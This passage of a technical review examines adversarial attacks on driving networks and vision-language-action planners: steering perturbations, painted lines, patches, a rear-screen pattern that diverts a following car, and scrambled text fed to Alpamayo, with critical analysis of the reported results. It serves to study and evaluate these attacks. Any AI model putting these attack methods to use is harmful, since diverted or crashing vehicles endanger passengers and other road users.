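The example car has a wheelbase L of 2.7 metres and a steering ratio of 15, so turning the steering wheel 15 degrees turns the front wheels one degree. The car drives straight at a constant 45 miles per hour, or 20.1 metres per second. Its lane-centering system can turn the steering wheel by at most 0.25 degrees every 10 milliseconds, the limit that Sato and colleagues report for OpenPilot.

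One frame lasts 50 milliseconds, so one bad frame can turn the steering wheel by at most 1.25 degrees. If the wheel stood at 1.25 degrees for the whole frame, the lateral acceleration would be 0.22 metres per second squared and the car would move sideways by 0.27 millimetres, which matches the 0.3 millimetres that Sato and colleagues give. The wheel actually turns gradually during the frame, which reduces the distance to about 0.1 millimetres. The frame also changes the car's heading slightly, so if the next frame is clean and the wheel returns at the same rate, the car drifts sideways at about one centimetre per second until the controller corrects it. A single bad frame is therefore harmless, whether the controller requests 2 degrees or 90, because the wheel cannot turn that far in one frame.

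A sustained attack is another matter. If every frame pushes the steering to its limit in the same direction, the lateral acceleration grows by a constant 4.4 metres per second squared each second. Engineers use the term jerk for this rate of growth. At constant jerk, the sideways distance grows with the cube of time:

distance = jerk × t³ / 6

The car then needs about 1.0 second, or 20 consecutive frames, to move 0.735 metres, the distance at which Sato and colleagues count it as leaving a highway lane. At 65 miles per hour, the jerk is 9.1 metres per second cubed and the time falls to about 0.8 seconds. On a narrow local road, where moving 0.285 metres is enough to leave the lane, the car needs about 0.7 seconds at 45 miles per hour. Sato and colleagues' simulated patches took roughly 0.9 seconds on average, slightly longer than this ideal attack.

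### How much the assumptions matter

The bicycle model ignores tyre slip. According to *Guaranteeing Consistency in a Motion Planning and Control Architecture* (2018), it is valid while lateral acceleration stays below half the product of the tyre friction coefficient and gravitational acceleration, or about 4.9 metres per second squared on a dry road with a coefficient of 1. The 45-mile-per-hour case ends just inside this limit, at 4.4, but the 65-mile-per-hour case ends at 7.1, so a real car at that speed would probably turn less sharply and take longer than 0.8 seconds. On a wet road, the model would fail earlier at both speeds.

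Other limits may also restrict an attack. UN Regulation 171 covers driver assistance that controls both steering and speed. It caps the jerk from steering at 5 metres per second cubed, averaged over half a second. For keeping a passenger car in its lane, a manufacturer may specify a lateral acceleration of at most 3 metres per second squared. The worked case at 65 miles per hour exceeds both figures. Even if a system enforced both as hard limits, an attack could still move the car 0.735 metres in about 1.0 second at either speed. Comma.ai's current *Safety* page for OpenPilot gives a similar figure of one metre sideways in 0.9 seconds, at the maximum steering OpenPilot's limits allow.

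All of these times are far below the 2.5 seconds that Sato and colleagues allow for a driver to react. Stretching the 45-mile-per-hour case to 2.5 seconds would mean making the steering about 15 times slower. The car would then need seven seconds to reach a lateral acceleration of 2 metres per second squared, which is too slow for many ordinary bends. A steering limit protects well against a single bad frame, but one strict enough to stop a persistent attack would also prevent normal driving.

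The attack doesn't have to work on every frame. Suppose it works on three frames out of four, evenly spread, and on each clean frame the controller turns the wheel back as fast as it can. The steering angle builds up at half the full rate, but because distance grows with the cube of time, the car still leaves the lane after about 1.3 seconds. If the attack works on 60 percent of frames, the car leaves the lane after 1.7 seconds, and about 53 percent is enough to push it out within 2.5 seconds. These figures don't account for the network's memory of earlier frames, which may smooth out an intermittent attack or prolong its effect.

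The calculation also omits delays in the steering motor, slopes and bends in the road, and resistance from the driver's hands on the wheel. Most importantly, it omits feedback from the road image. The altered image from Chernikova and colleagues changed the predicted angle by two degrees. If that is a steering-wheel angle and the error stays constant, the car in the example leaves a highway lane after about two seconds at 45 miles per hour. But as the car drifts, its camera sees the road from an off-centre position, and a network trained like DAVE-2 steers back towards the centre.

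Suppose the network steers back by six degrees for each metre off-centre, roughly what the car needs to return within two seconds at this speed. The correction cancels the two-degree error once the car is a third of a metre from the centre, and the car settles there. At that offset, the car stays inside a highway lane but crosses the line on a narrow local road. To push the car further, the perturbation must produce a larger error or also weaken the network's response to the drift.

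## Experiments on recorded driving images

The cheapest way to test an attack on a steering model is to alter recorded road images and compare the model's outputs with and without the change. These open-loop tests need no car, and researchers can run them on thousands of frames. Most tests before 2025 used small networks that processed one frame at a time, so their results are now mainly of historical interest. More recent studies apply the same method to planners that use several cameras.

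The experiments grew out of software testing. In 2017, Pei, Cao and colleagues published DeepXplore, which searched for changes to an image, such as different lighting or small black rectangles, that made several steering networks produce conflicting outputs. In 2018, Tian, Pei and colleagues published DeepTest, which applied changes such as simulated bad weather and checked whether the steering stayed roughly the same. Both methods compare outputs because nobody can write down the correct steering angle for every image. They were meant to find faults before the cars reached the road, and most of the changes were easy to see, whereas the attack studies that followed looked for changes too small to notice.

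### The first attacks on steering networks

In 2019, Chernikova and colleagues first reduced steering to three classes. Angles within 3.75 degrees of straight ahead counted as "straight", which covered 70 percent of the images, and the rest split evenly into "left" and "right". Epoch classified 90 percent of the images correctly and the DAVE-2 remake 86 percent, compared with 70 percent for a network that always predicts "straight".

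The team attacked each of 300 images twice, once towards each wrong class, for a total of 600 attacks. With no limit on the perturbation, every attack succeeded. For the Epoch model, an L2 size of 0.82 was enough for a 100 percent success rate. A perturbation of that size, spread evenly over the image's 49,152 values, changes each value by slightly less than one brightness step.

Fooling the DAVE-2 remake took changes with an L2 size of 121.01, and Chernikova and colleagues suggested that the network's greater complexity made it more robust. The figure is hard to accept, because even turning a completely black image white has an L2 size of only 222. A size of 121 is more than half that maximum, equivalent to shifting every value by 139 brightness steps, yet they describe the altered images as very similar to the originals, only darker. Perhaps a few difficult images needed far larger changes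 than the printed examples. Or the figure may use the 0-to-255 brightness scale, in which case it would correspond to 0.47 on the scale used for Epoch, and the larger network would be no harder to fool.

The team attacked the steering angle itself only in Epoch, on 100 images, and reported that the squared error grew by a factor of up to 69. This factor is a poor guide to danger. The median factor was 2.43, or only about 1.6 without the squaring. The largest squared error after the attack was 0.014, which is an error of about 3 degrees when converted back from the scaled angles. The error whose square grew 69-fold must therefore have started at about a third of a degree or less.

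Even the largest error under attack was smaller than Epoch's typical error in normal testing, where its mean squared error was 0.03, equivalent to about 4.3 degrees. The network was unusually accurate on the 100 images used in the attack, with no error above 1.1 degrees beforehand.

The printed example, in which the predicted angle moves from -4.25 to -2.25 degrees, seems to be this worst case. Its caption gives a squared error of 0.0016 before the attack, which corresponds to one degree. Since the attack moved the prediction away from the driver's angle, that angle must have been -5.25 degrees, and the error after the attack was three degrees, or a squared error of 0.0144. The caption instead gives 0.05, which corresponds to 5.6 degrees and is more than three times the stated maximum. This figure is probably a misprint, though Chernikova and colleagues kept it in the published version.

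The perturbations were extremely small, with half having an L2 size of 0.05 or less. An ordinary image file stores brightness in whole steps, so it could hold a perturbation of that size only as one-step changes to about 160 of the image's 49,152 values. If an attacker altered the image before the computer rounded it to whole steps, the rounding might remove much of the effect.

In 2020, Deng and colleagues used a much higher threshold for success, a shift of 0.3 on a scale from -1 to 1. This is about three times the typical error of their networks and more than the typical error of 0.21 from always steering straight ahead. Besides Epoch and a DAVE-2 remake, they attacked VGG16, an image classifier with 68 million parameters that they adapted for steering. The table gives the success rates when the attacker knows the network.

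| Attack | Epoch | DAVE-2 remake | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated gradient sign | 59.2% | 31.8% | 16.2% |
| Search for each image | 91.2% | 99.3% | 95.8% |
| Universal perturbation found by search | 100% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Generator, new pattern for each image | 100% | 99.5% | 98.0% |
| Generator, one fixed pattern | 99.8% | 96.4% | 96.3% |

Deng and colleagues concluded that complex networks are harder to attack, but the evidence for this comes mostly from the gradient-sign attack, which was restricted to small pixel changes. The other four attacks each succeeded on more than 95 percent of images against VGG16, the largest network.

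The fixed patterns did as well as those tailored to each image, although *Adversarial Driving* found them much less effective at equal strength. This is probably because the attacks differed in size. The universal perturbation found by search distorted the images more than the others, and on one example frame it moved the output by 0.72. The search for each image moved the same output by 0.31, because it aimed for a shift of exactly 0.3. That was also the threshold for success, so some of its failures may have fallen just short.

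Deng and colleagues amplified the generator's patterns and found that they resembled the yellow and white lane lines in the original image. The generator had learned to draw faint imitations of the lines that the networks used to steer.

### One perturbation for a whole video

*UniAda* presents an attack that targets steering and speed together. It was first published in a journal in 2024, and its open version dates from April 2026. For each of 14 driving videos of 15 to 66 frames, the attack computes one perturbation and adds it to every frame of that video.

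Seven of the videos come from the CARLA simulator. They test CILR and CILRS, which have nearly the same design, except that CILRS also learns to estimate the car's speed. The other seven show real roads and test MotionTransformer, which combines the camera image with optical flow, a map of how each part of the picture moves between frames. The perturbation could change a pixel by at most 2 brightness steps in the simulated videos and 5 in the real ones.

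UniAda balances the two goals by adjusting their weights, which both start at one half. After each batch of five frames, the algorithm uses the size of each goal's weighted gradient to measure how strongly that goal influences the perturbation. It also measures the progress made toward each goal since the start. It then raises the weight of a goal that has fallen behind and lowers the weight of one that is ahead.

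In a simulated video of a car stopping behind a black car, the speed error rose first, so the weight shifted towards steering. The final steering error was 18.6 degrees, compared with 9.6 degrees when the weights stayed equal. The speed error was about 24 kilometres per hour in both cases.

On average across the videos, the perturbations moved the steering by 29.2 degrees on CILRS, 25.6 on CILR and 3.54 on MotionTransformer. The speed errors were 22.3, 19.6 and 11.0 kilometres per hour, respectively. Most of the speed error on MotionTransformer came from adaptive weighting, since equal weights produced only 1.1 kilometres per hour.

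MotionTransformer's steering moved only about an eighth as far as that of CILRS, even though it received the larger perturbation. This may be because the attack changed only the camera image and left the optical flow intact. If so, the result is less reassuring than it looks, because software normally computes optical flow from the same camera frames, and an attacker who altered those frames would affect both inputs. But the networks also differed in design, training data and whether they drove on real or simulated roads, so the experiment can't identify the cause.

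The averages also don't show how widely the errors varied. MotionTransformer's mean steering error was 8.2 degrees in one video and 0.7 in another. Its error exceeded 3.5 degrees on a third of the frames, compared with 96 percent for CILRS.

Six of the seven simulated videos show a car coming to a stop, and CILR's largest average steering error, 43.4 degrees, occurred at a red light. A slow car hardly moves sideways whatever its steering angle, so the false acceleration is probably the greater danger in these scenes. UniAda computed and evaluated each perturbation on the same frames, so it is unclear whether the perturbation would work on the next stretch of road.

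Comparing UniAda with other attacks shows how much the search method matters. At the same limit, a single gradient-sign step moved the steering of CILRS by only 1.0 degree. An attack that tailored a perturbation to each frame moved it by 16.6 degrees, compared with 29.2 for UniAda. The per-frame attack could have applied UniAda's universal perturbation to every frame, so its lower figure must come from a less effective search.

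### Planners that choose among candidate paths

Recent research planners often select a path from a list of candidates. *Off the Rails* (Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues, 2026) attacks four such planners. They combine images from three cameras into an overhead map of the surroundings, score each candidate path, and choose the one with the highest score. DiffusionDrive refines a small set of typical paths in two steps, while the three GTRS planners score between 4,096 and 16,384 paths. The attacker only needs to change the ranking so that a dangerous path already on the list gets the highest score.

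The DERAIL attack changes each pixel in the front camera's image by up to 8 brightness steps. Its objective rewards three kinds of bad driving: pressing forward without swerving, drifting sideways and braking abruptly. Bouzidi and colleagues tested it on recorded scenes from NAVSIM, a benchmark that simulates a car following the planned path and checks whether it would leave the drivable area or cause a collision.

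| Planner | Collisions without attack | Collisions with attack | Off-road without attack | Off-road with attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 1.0% | 38.4% | 2.0% | 32.0% |
| GTRS-DP | 11.3% | 50.7% | 3.5% | 60.4% |
| GTRS-Aug | 9.5% | 45.0% | 0.4% | 47.9% |
| GTRS-Dense | 7.9% | 25.8% | 1.0% | 10.5% |

The attack success rate is less informative than these rates because Bouzidi and colleagues count any drop in the driving score as a success. They report a success rate of 100 percent for all four planners, but by the same criterion a patch of random texture also succeeded every time against GTRS-Aug in one recorded drive, without changing the collision rate.

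The attack's effect depended heavily on its objective. Another attack with the same pixel limit tried to disturb the network's internal image features as much as possible, but DiffusionDrive's collision rate stayed at 1.0 percent, so a large disturbance inside the network need not change the chosen path. Larger pixel changes caused more collisions until the effect levelled off. On a smaller set of scenes, GTRS-Aug's collision rate rose from about 11 to 30 percent with a limit of 2 brightness steps, to 51 percent with 8 steps, and to 54 percent with either 16 or 32 steps.

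Computing the perturbation took one to two seconds per frame, which is too slow for a moving car. With a single perturbation prepared in advance, DiffusionDrive's collision rate reached 35 percent, compared with 44 percent for tailored perturbations in the same test. On GTRS-Dense, the prepared perturbation raised the collision rate only from 11 percent to 15 percent, while tailored ones raised it to 37 percent.

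Bouzidi and colleagues also pasted an optimised pattern onto the nearest suitable vehicle in the recorded images, covering half its height and half its width. The collision rate rose from 1.3 to 13.6 percent for DiffusionDrive, but only from 9.3 to 10.7 percent for GTRS-DP. The pattern existed only in the image files, so the test doesn't include the effects of printing or real lighting, although they call it a physical attack.

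None of the four planners runs a separate, rule-based check on the chosen path before the car follows it. Waymo's cars do, so these collision rates don't apply to them directly. The results show how important that check is when the learned scores are wrong.

### Models that explain their plans

There is less evidence on vision-language-action models, and most of it concerns NVIDIA's Alpamayo family. *Say the Same, Act Differently* (2026) describes a white-box attack that alters all 16 of Alpamayo's input images, from four cameras at four moments. It aims to change the planned path without changing the model's written explanation. If it succeeds, checking the explanation would not reveal the attack. The test compares the model's 6.4-second plans with the recorded movements of other traffic in 154 clips.

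Two studies of ordinary image disturbances indicate how sensitive such models are without an attacker. In *When and How Severely*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) ran Alpamayo R1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on 1,996 recorded clips. They applied eight disturbances affecting the sensor, the exposure or the clarity of the air. Even on clean images, the planned path differed from the recorded one by an average of 1.31 metres when the car was keeping its lane and 3.11 metres when turning right. An attack that shifts the path by a metre therefore has to be judged against these errors.

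*Lost in Fog* (2026) also used 1,996 clips and eight disturbances. It found that the path changed much less when the model's explanation stayed the same. But the mean deviation in those cases was 4.13 metres, more than the width of a typical highway lane, and the median was 2.16 metres. Some of this deviation may be along the road, for example because the car plans to brake earlier, and the distance alone doesn't distinguish that from a move into the next lane.

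### Why attacks rarely transfer

Deng and colleagues tested three kinds of attack on networks other than the ones they were built on. Across 18 combinations, the average success rate was 4 percent and the median was 2 percent. In one exceptional case, a universal perturbation built on VGG16 changed the DAVE-2 remake's output by more than 0.3 on 30 percent of images. The generator's image-specific patterns transferred worst, succeeding on average less than 1 percent of the time.

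This surprised Deng and colleagues because attacks on image classifiers often transfer. They hypothesized that steering networks may fit the same data with quite different functions, but left testing this for later.

The success criterion may explain part of the difference. An attack on a classifier can succeed with a small change if the image is already near a decision boundary, but an attack on steering has to move the output by a fixed and rather large amount. The worked example of two networks with partly similar gradients showed that a transferred perturbation can have a real effect and still fall far short of 0.3. The universal perturbations found by search distorted the images most and transferred best, at about 9 percent on average, which also fits this explanation. Measuring the average shift in the intended direction would help to decide between the two explanations, because that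 shift should be close to zero if the networks had learned unrelated functions.

Attacks may transfer poorly even between networks with similar designs. *UniAda* reports only weak transfer from CILRS to CILR, although both networks have the same kind of image-processing layers and were trained on the same simulated driving.

Bouzidi and colleagues found almost no transfer between DiffusionDrive and the GTRS planners, which use different image-processing networks and scale the camera picture to different sizes. Fine patterns that survive one planner's scaling may disappear in another's. Transfer within the GTRS family was somewhat better: a perturbation built on GTRS-DP raised GTRS-Dense's collision rate from 6.3 to 10.1 percent, and one built on GTRS-Dense raised GTRS-DP's from 5.1 to 11.4 percent. Bouzidi and colleagues call this effect statistically meaningful, but the percentages correspond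 to a sample of 79 scenes, so the increases amount to three and five extra collisions.

The clearest counterexample is the rear-screen attack by Sun and colleagues. They built the pattern on one driving model and tested it in simulation on variants with different later layers, including one that they had trained further. By one of their measures of success, the attack worked every time. The models all used the same type of image-processing network, ResNet-34, and the pattern didn't have to be faint. The experiment is like attacking a car whose software has changed since the attacker obtained a copy, which is easier than attacking a car from another manufacturer.

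Difficult traffic situations transfer between driving models better than faint pixel changes do. *Challenger* (2025) generates realistic videos in which other vehicles behave awkwardly, and keeps those that make one end-to-end model fail. A substantial share of these videos also caused failures in the other three models tested. The scenes contain a real driving problem, so another model can fail on them even if its image processing doesn't share the first model's weaknesses.

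The evidence on faint perturbations is therefore discouraging for an attacker without the manufacturer's model. But Deng's 4 percent is not an upper limit, because the attacks were not designed to transfer between models. Bouzidi and colleagues suggest optimising a perturbation against several models at once and randomly resizing the images during the search, so that the result depends less on the details of any one model.

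### Whether the car would leave its lane

Deng and colleagues illustrated their threshold by drawing the path such an error would produce, which clearly leads the wrong way. But neither a drawing nor a recording can show how the network would respond once the car began to drift.

The same open-loop error of 3.54 degrees on MotionTransformer could take a car out of its lane or leave it there, depending on whether the model steers back towards the centre as the car drifts. If the error refers to the steering wheel and stays constant, the example car used earlier would leave a highway lane after about 1.5 seconds at 45 miles per hour without correction. With the correction of six degrees per metre assumed earlier, it would settle about 0.6 metres from the centre and stay in its lane.

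NAVSIM also simulates the car's movement along the planned path, but the planner receives no new images during the simulation, and the other vehicles keep to their recorded movements. DiffusionDrive's 38 percent is the share of individual plans that would end in a collision if the car followed them without replanning. A real car would replan many times before reaching the end of such a path. *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026) tests patterns on other vehicles in 220 recorded scenarios and counts an attack as successful if the victim's car would brake at 3 metres per second squared or more within three frames. This measures a dangerous reaction directly, but the recording can't show whether a following driver would stop in time.

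Recorded data can also make an attack look weaker than it is. In *ReasonBreak*, Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues (2026) scrambled words and changed letters in the text that Alpamayo receives with its camera images. For each of 195 recorded samples, they tried many versions of the text and counted a success if any version increased the path error by more than a set amount. They succeeded in 34 percent of cases against Alpamayo 1 and 12 percent against Alpamayo 1.5. In closed-loop simulation, they made only one random change at each step, yet the success rates were 72 and 48 percent. The two tests used different scenes and criteria, so the rates aren't directly comparable. Teymoorianfard and colleagues treat the recorded test as an upper bound on what an attacker can achieve, but it leaves out errors that build up as the car drives.

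## Experiments in closed-loop simulation and on model cars

Closed-loop tests show whether a car recovers from the first error or drifts further. Researchers usually run them in CARLA, an open-source simulator of city driving that draws new camera images as the car moves. CARLA can also pause until the driving software or the attack software has finished computing.

### Black lines on the road

*Simple Physical Adversarial Examples against End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models* (Boloor, He and colleagues, 2019) describes one of the earliest closed-loop attacks, which used only black lines drawn on straight roads, left bends and right bends in the CARLA simulator. The lines resembled skid marks, which human drivers ignore. The team attacked two networks supplied with CARLA, both of which convert the camera image directly into steering, throttle and brake commands. One had learned by imitating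 recorded driving, and the other by trial and error with rewards.

The team couldn't easily use gradients, because a line's effect on the car's path depends on the simulator as well as the network. Instead, they moved the lines step by step across the road, rotated them, and ran the simulation for each arrangement. Some arrangements made the cars driven by both networks leave their lane or crash, though the network trained with rewards failed more often. Right bends were the easiest to attack.

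To find out why, the team traced the imitation network's strongest internal responses back to the parts of the image that caused them. On a normal right bend, the network responded mainly to the double yellow line in the middle of the road and steered right, at +0.58. With two black lines on the road, it responded mainly to those and steered left, at -0.18. This resembled its response to the kerb on an ordinary left bend, where it steered at -0.24. Boloor and colleagues therefore suspect that the black lines had the same effect on the network as a kerb. The patterns from Deng and colleagues' generator also imitated features that the networks used for steering, in that case lane lines.

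In a follow-up, *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models* (2019), Boloor, Garimella and colleagues let each of the two lines have its own position and angle. Trying every combination would have taken 12,960 simulations of 20 to 40 seconds each, so the team used Bayesian optimisation. This method uses the results so far to estimate how well each untried pattern would work and how uncertain that estimate is. It then tests the pattern with the largest expected improvement over the best one found. The team first tested 400 random patterns, then let the algorithm choose 600 more.

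The result depended heavily on whether the algorithm tried to maximise the sum of the steering angles in the desired direction, the car's distance from its normal path, or the absolute difference between its steering and its normal steering, summed over all frames. The table gives the share of the 600 chosen patterns that sent the imitation network's car into the opposite lane or into a collision. No pattern caused a collision on the left bend.

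| Quantity maximised | Left bend: wrong lane | Straight: wrong lane | Straight: collision | Right bend: wrong lane | Right bend: collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of steering angles | 81.8% | 1.0% | 0% | 24.5% | 9.5% |
| Distance from normal path | 35.4% | 76.2% | 2.5% | 40.2% | 24.0% |
| Difference from normal steering | 99.8% | 77.3% | 7.5% | 100% | 95.2% |

The sum of steering angles did so badly on the straight road because the network could recover from a swerve. Its developers had trained it from randomly shifted starting positions, so it steered back afterwards, and the left and right angles cancelled out in the sum. An attack that pushed the car into the opposite lane could therefore score no better than one that failed.

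The experiment shows that an attacker who can test patterns on the same bend with the same network will find one that works. The high percentages don't mean that a black line on a bend will usually cause a crash. The algorithm concentrates on patterns similar to those that have already worked, so many of the 600 are probably similar to one another.

Boloor and colleagues also looked for lines that would make the car take the wrong turn at a junction without breaking any rule. They recorded how the network steered when told to take the attacker's route, then searched for lines that produced similar steering under the original instruction. When the car was supposed to turn right, 25.9 percent of patterns made it go straight on and 1.4 percent made it turn left. They found at least one working pattern for each of the six possible diversions except making the car turn left when it should have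 gone straight.

### Attacks on complete driving agents

These networks belonged to an old version of CARLA and controlled the car directly. In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) point out that newer software combines the network with other parts. They examined complete driving systems, called driving agents, from a public competition, the CARLA Leaderboard. In many of these agents, the network outputs waypoints, and a PID controller, a standard feedback formula, converts them into steering and throttle. The agents NEAT and TCP also use GPS to check the waypoints, and if these lead too far from the next point on the route, the agent steers towards that point instead.

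Wong and colleagues attacked NEAT, TCP and a third agent, Rails, with adversarial patches placed in the simulated scene. Their attacker knew the weights of the network that processes the camera images but had no access to the rest of the agent. Patches meant to stop the car often worked across agents. Patches meant to steer it out of its lane were less reliable, because the controller or the GPS rule could override the network's wrong output. The GPS rule compares directions, so it doesn't prevent needless stops.

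A success rate measured without the rest of the car can therefore overstate the danger. In *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026) put patches on a simulated bus shelter and roadside billboard and tested three models that interpret the scene and recommend an action in words. In 73.5 to 76.0 percent of the sampled frames, the models recommended the action the attacker wanted, either accelerating towards a pedestrian on a crossing or turning into a concrete barrier. Without the patches, they made inappropriate recommendations in 4 to 6 percent of frames.

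The errors lasted six to eight frames in a row, or three to four seconds at the sampling rate of two frames a second. That would be long enough for a crash, but Fernandez and colleagues counted recommendations, so the result doesn't show how often a car would have hit anything. Each patch also required about 6,000 queries to a model, which an attacker would find very hard to make to a car on sale.

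### Attacks on some of the frames

An attacker who aims sound or radio waves at a camera may disturb only some of the frames. Sahu and colleagues tested how much this matters on Transfuser and Interfuser, two high-ranking Leaderboard agents that combine cameras with LiDAR. They altered only the camera images. The driving score measures performance as the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each offence: 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. The table gives the scores for the blur that sound waves can cause.

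| Frames blurred | Transfuser | Interfuser |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 74.2 |
| Every 11th | 36.0 | 70.0 |
| Every 4th | 18.0 | 26.1 |
| All | 0.1 | 1.5 |

At 20 frames a second, blurring every 11th frame affects about two images a second. Under this attack, Transfuser completed the route but collided with vehicles twice, for a score of 100 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 36. On average, it stayed as close to the centre of its lane as it did without the attack, so occasional blur seems to have affected its response to traffic more than its lane keeping. When every frame was blurred, the car collided 11 times and got stuck after 65 percent of the route.

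Interfuser lost only a few points when every 11th frame was blurred. Sahu and colleagues credit its safety controller, which applies safety limits to the network's output before the car acts on it. In normal driving, the same caution led Interfuser to make so many unnecessary stops that it ran out of time after 74 percent of the route.

The results for the other two attacks are much less regular. Strong electromagnetic interference on every frame stopped Transfuser almost at the start, but the agent drove perfectly when the interference hit every fourth frame and had three collisions when it hit every 11th. Interfuser got a perfect score in three of the nine interference tests, better than its score with no attack. All the tests used the same 1,130-metre route, and each score seems to come from a single run, so chance probably explains much of this variation. The steady decline under blur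 is more convincing because it appears in both agents.

Zeng and colleagues also attacked intermittently, altering every tenth frame on ten simulated routes. Their method, Adversarial Flow Matching, converts an image into a compact numerical code, changes the code slightly and generates a new image from it. The altered images look more natural than those with ordinary pixel noise. The method searches for a change that would disrupt the target's transformer, a network component that relates different parts of the input to one another. The search gives extra weight to the road area.

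On individual recorded frames, the attack succeeded in 69 to 88 percent of attempts against Transfuser and in 86 to 87 percent against SimLingo, a vision-language-action model. An attempt counted as successful if the planned path led to a collision, left the road or strayed too far out of the lane. In closed-loop driving, the attack reduced the average share of a route that SimLingo completed from 100 to 17 percent.

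A comparison of several attacks on SimLingo shows that tests on individual frames can be a poor guide to the outcome of a drive. An attack that only changes colours succeeded on 32 percent of recorded daytime frames, the lowest rate of the six methods tested, but in closed loop it stopped the car from setting off on any of the ten routes. The single-step gradient-sign attack succeeded on 79 percent of the recorded frames, but in closed loop the car completed 42 percent of the distance.

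Route completion alone is also a poor measure of danger, since a car that never moves scores zero. Adversarial Flow Matching left the car stuck on 60 percent of routes, but it also had an off-road rate of 40 percent, compared with 15 percent for the gradient-sign attack.

The method takes 6.7 seconds to alter one frame. At 20 frames a second, an attack on every tenth frame has only half a second for each, so the closed-loop result depends on the simulator pausing while the method runs. Zeng and colleagues suggest preparing the perturbations in advance and printing them on roadside objects, but a pattern confined to one object is a different attack from the one they tested.

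They also argue that the attacker needs to know only that the target contains a transformer. However, the main attack calculates gradients through the target's own image-processing network, which requires access to that network's weights. Their transfer tests better indicate what an attacker could do without those weights. Images made to attack SimLingo succeeded against Transfuser in 12.8 percent of cases, and images made to attack Transfuser succeeded against SimLingo in 46.7 percent.

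The higher figure may have little to do with this particular method, because the five other attacks had rates between 45 and 51 percent in the same test. The colour-changing attack had a higher rate when transferred (45 percent) than when aimed directly at SimLingo (25 to 32 percent). Perhaps SimLingo handles images from Transfuser's data set badly after almost any alteration. The study doesn't include a comparison with random noise, which would help settle this.

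### Diverting a car with a screen

Boloor and colleagues' painted lines can divert a car only if a single fixed pattern works for the whole turn. In JackZebra, an attack by Sun and colleagues, the attacker's vehicle drives about 12 metres ahead of the victim and displays a pattern on a rear screen, changing it as the victim responds.

The attacker prepares five patterns in advance. They are designed to make the victim steer 18 or 6 degrees to the left, straight ahead, or 6 or 18 degrees to the right. Each has to work in surroundings that the attacker can't fully predict, so the preparation solves a min-max problem:

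minimise over p, maximise over b and s: J(planned path, attacker's path)

Here p is the pattern on the screen, b is a small change to the rest of the image, and s is a small change to the victim's other inputs, such as its GPS target. J measures the gap between the path the victim's model plans and the one the attacker wants. The software repeatedly adjusts p to reduce J, and at regular intervals it adjusts b and s to increase it. The resulting pattern should still work in unfavourable surroundings, within the limits on b and s.

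On the road, the attacker's rear camera detects the victim's car. Its width in the image indicates its distance, and its position in the image indicates whether it is drifting left or right. By combining this with its own GPS position, the attacking vehicle estimates how far the victim is from the attacker's route and how far its heading is off. The steering correction is then:

correction = -k₁ × sideways offset - k₂ × heading error

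The constants k₁ and k₂ set how strongly the system reacts. The screen shows whichever of the five patterns is closest to the desired correction, and changes only if that correction has shifted by more than about 4 degrees. In one simulated run, the victim should have turned left at a junction. When it began to drift left, the system switched to the pattern for 6 degrees right, and the victim drove straight on behind the attacker.

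Sun and colleagues took 13 routes from the CARLA benchmark Bench2Drive and planned three diversions from each, with one, two or three junctions. A diversion succeeded if the victim came within about 6 metres of the attacker's destination in time. The attack succeeded on 34 of the 39 diversions against each of two agents, SimLingo and TCP. Across both agents, it succeeded in 25 of 26 attempts with one junction, 23 of 26 with two and 20 of 26 with three. Some failures were unrelated to the patterns, such as those caused by simulator crashes or by roads too narrow for the two vehicles to keep their formation.

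The feedback matters because the individual patterns are unreliable. After a change of pattern, the victim's steering moved in the intended direction 73 percent of the time for SimLingo and 78 percent for TCP, compared with about 50 percent by chance. With this error rate, a car shown a fixed sequence of patterns would probably leave the attacker's intended route within a few junctions.

It is less clear how much of the effect comes from the patterns. The attacker's vehicle drives the desired route right in front of the victim, and a driving model may tend to follow the vehicle ahead whatever its screen shows. Sun and colleagues report no simulated run in which the same vehicle led with its screen off. The weather tests provide some indirect evidence that the patterns matter. On one route, the victim followed the attacker to the end in 11 of 14 combinations of weather and light. Two of the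 three failures occurred in heavy rain, which blurred the view. In the third, low sun reflected off the back of the attacker's vehicle and changed the colours of the pattern. The victim's camera still had a clear view of the vehicle, so a tendency to follow the vehicle ahead wasn't enough in that case.

It is unclear how the GPS rule that Wong and colleagues describe affected the result for TCP. The rule should steer the car back towards its route when the network's waypoints lead elsewhere. Sun and colleagues used TCP's default settings but don't discuss the rule, so it could have been inactive in their version, or the patterns could have overcome it.

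The transfer tests used patterns built on one version of TCP to attack two others, on only four routes. One of the attacked models followed the attacker's route to the end every time. The other, which the team had trained further, covered between 79 and 100 percent of it.

The diverted cars mostly obeyed traffic rules. They ran none of seven red lights, but at two of five stop signs the victim failed to make the required second stop after the attacker's vehicle moved off. SimLingo also braked hard less often under attack than in normal driving on the same routes, averaging 44 hard-braking events compared with 97. This supports the claim that passengers might not notice the attack from the ride alone, but it also suggests that SimLingo's normal driving is much rougher than a robotaxi company could offer its customers.

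### A model car and a full-size test car

Sun and colleagues repeated part of the attack with a DonkeyCar, a small self-driving kit car with a Raspberry Pi computer and a camera. The car sent its images over Wi-Fi to a server, where TCP computed the steering. A second small car drove ahead with a phone on its back as the screen. Both cars drove indoors, in two settings with different floors and lighting.

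The victim was supposed to drive straight. Without a pattern, its average steering angle stayed within 1.4 degrees of straight ahead. In the first setting, the left-turn pattern produced an average steering angle of 20.5 degrees to the left, and the right-turn pattern produced 13.1 degrees to the right, on a scale of up to 60 degrees either way. In the second setting, the right-turn pattern produced 10.0 degrees.

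The experiment supports the claim that a pattern shown on a real screen and captured by a real camera can influence a physical car's steering. But the phone displayed the patterns in a fixed order, without the feedback that makes the simulated attack work, and the two runs lasted about 30 seconds in total. There were no junctions and no destination, so the experiment did not test whether the attack can divert a physical car.

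Although *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks* (Mohan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used a full-size car, its experiment was even further from an attack on the road. The team installed three types of path-predicting network in an Audi Q8 with LiDAR and six cameras, and drove it through three junctions. The networks ran live but never controlled the car, so the test was open-loop.

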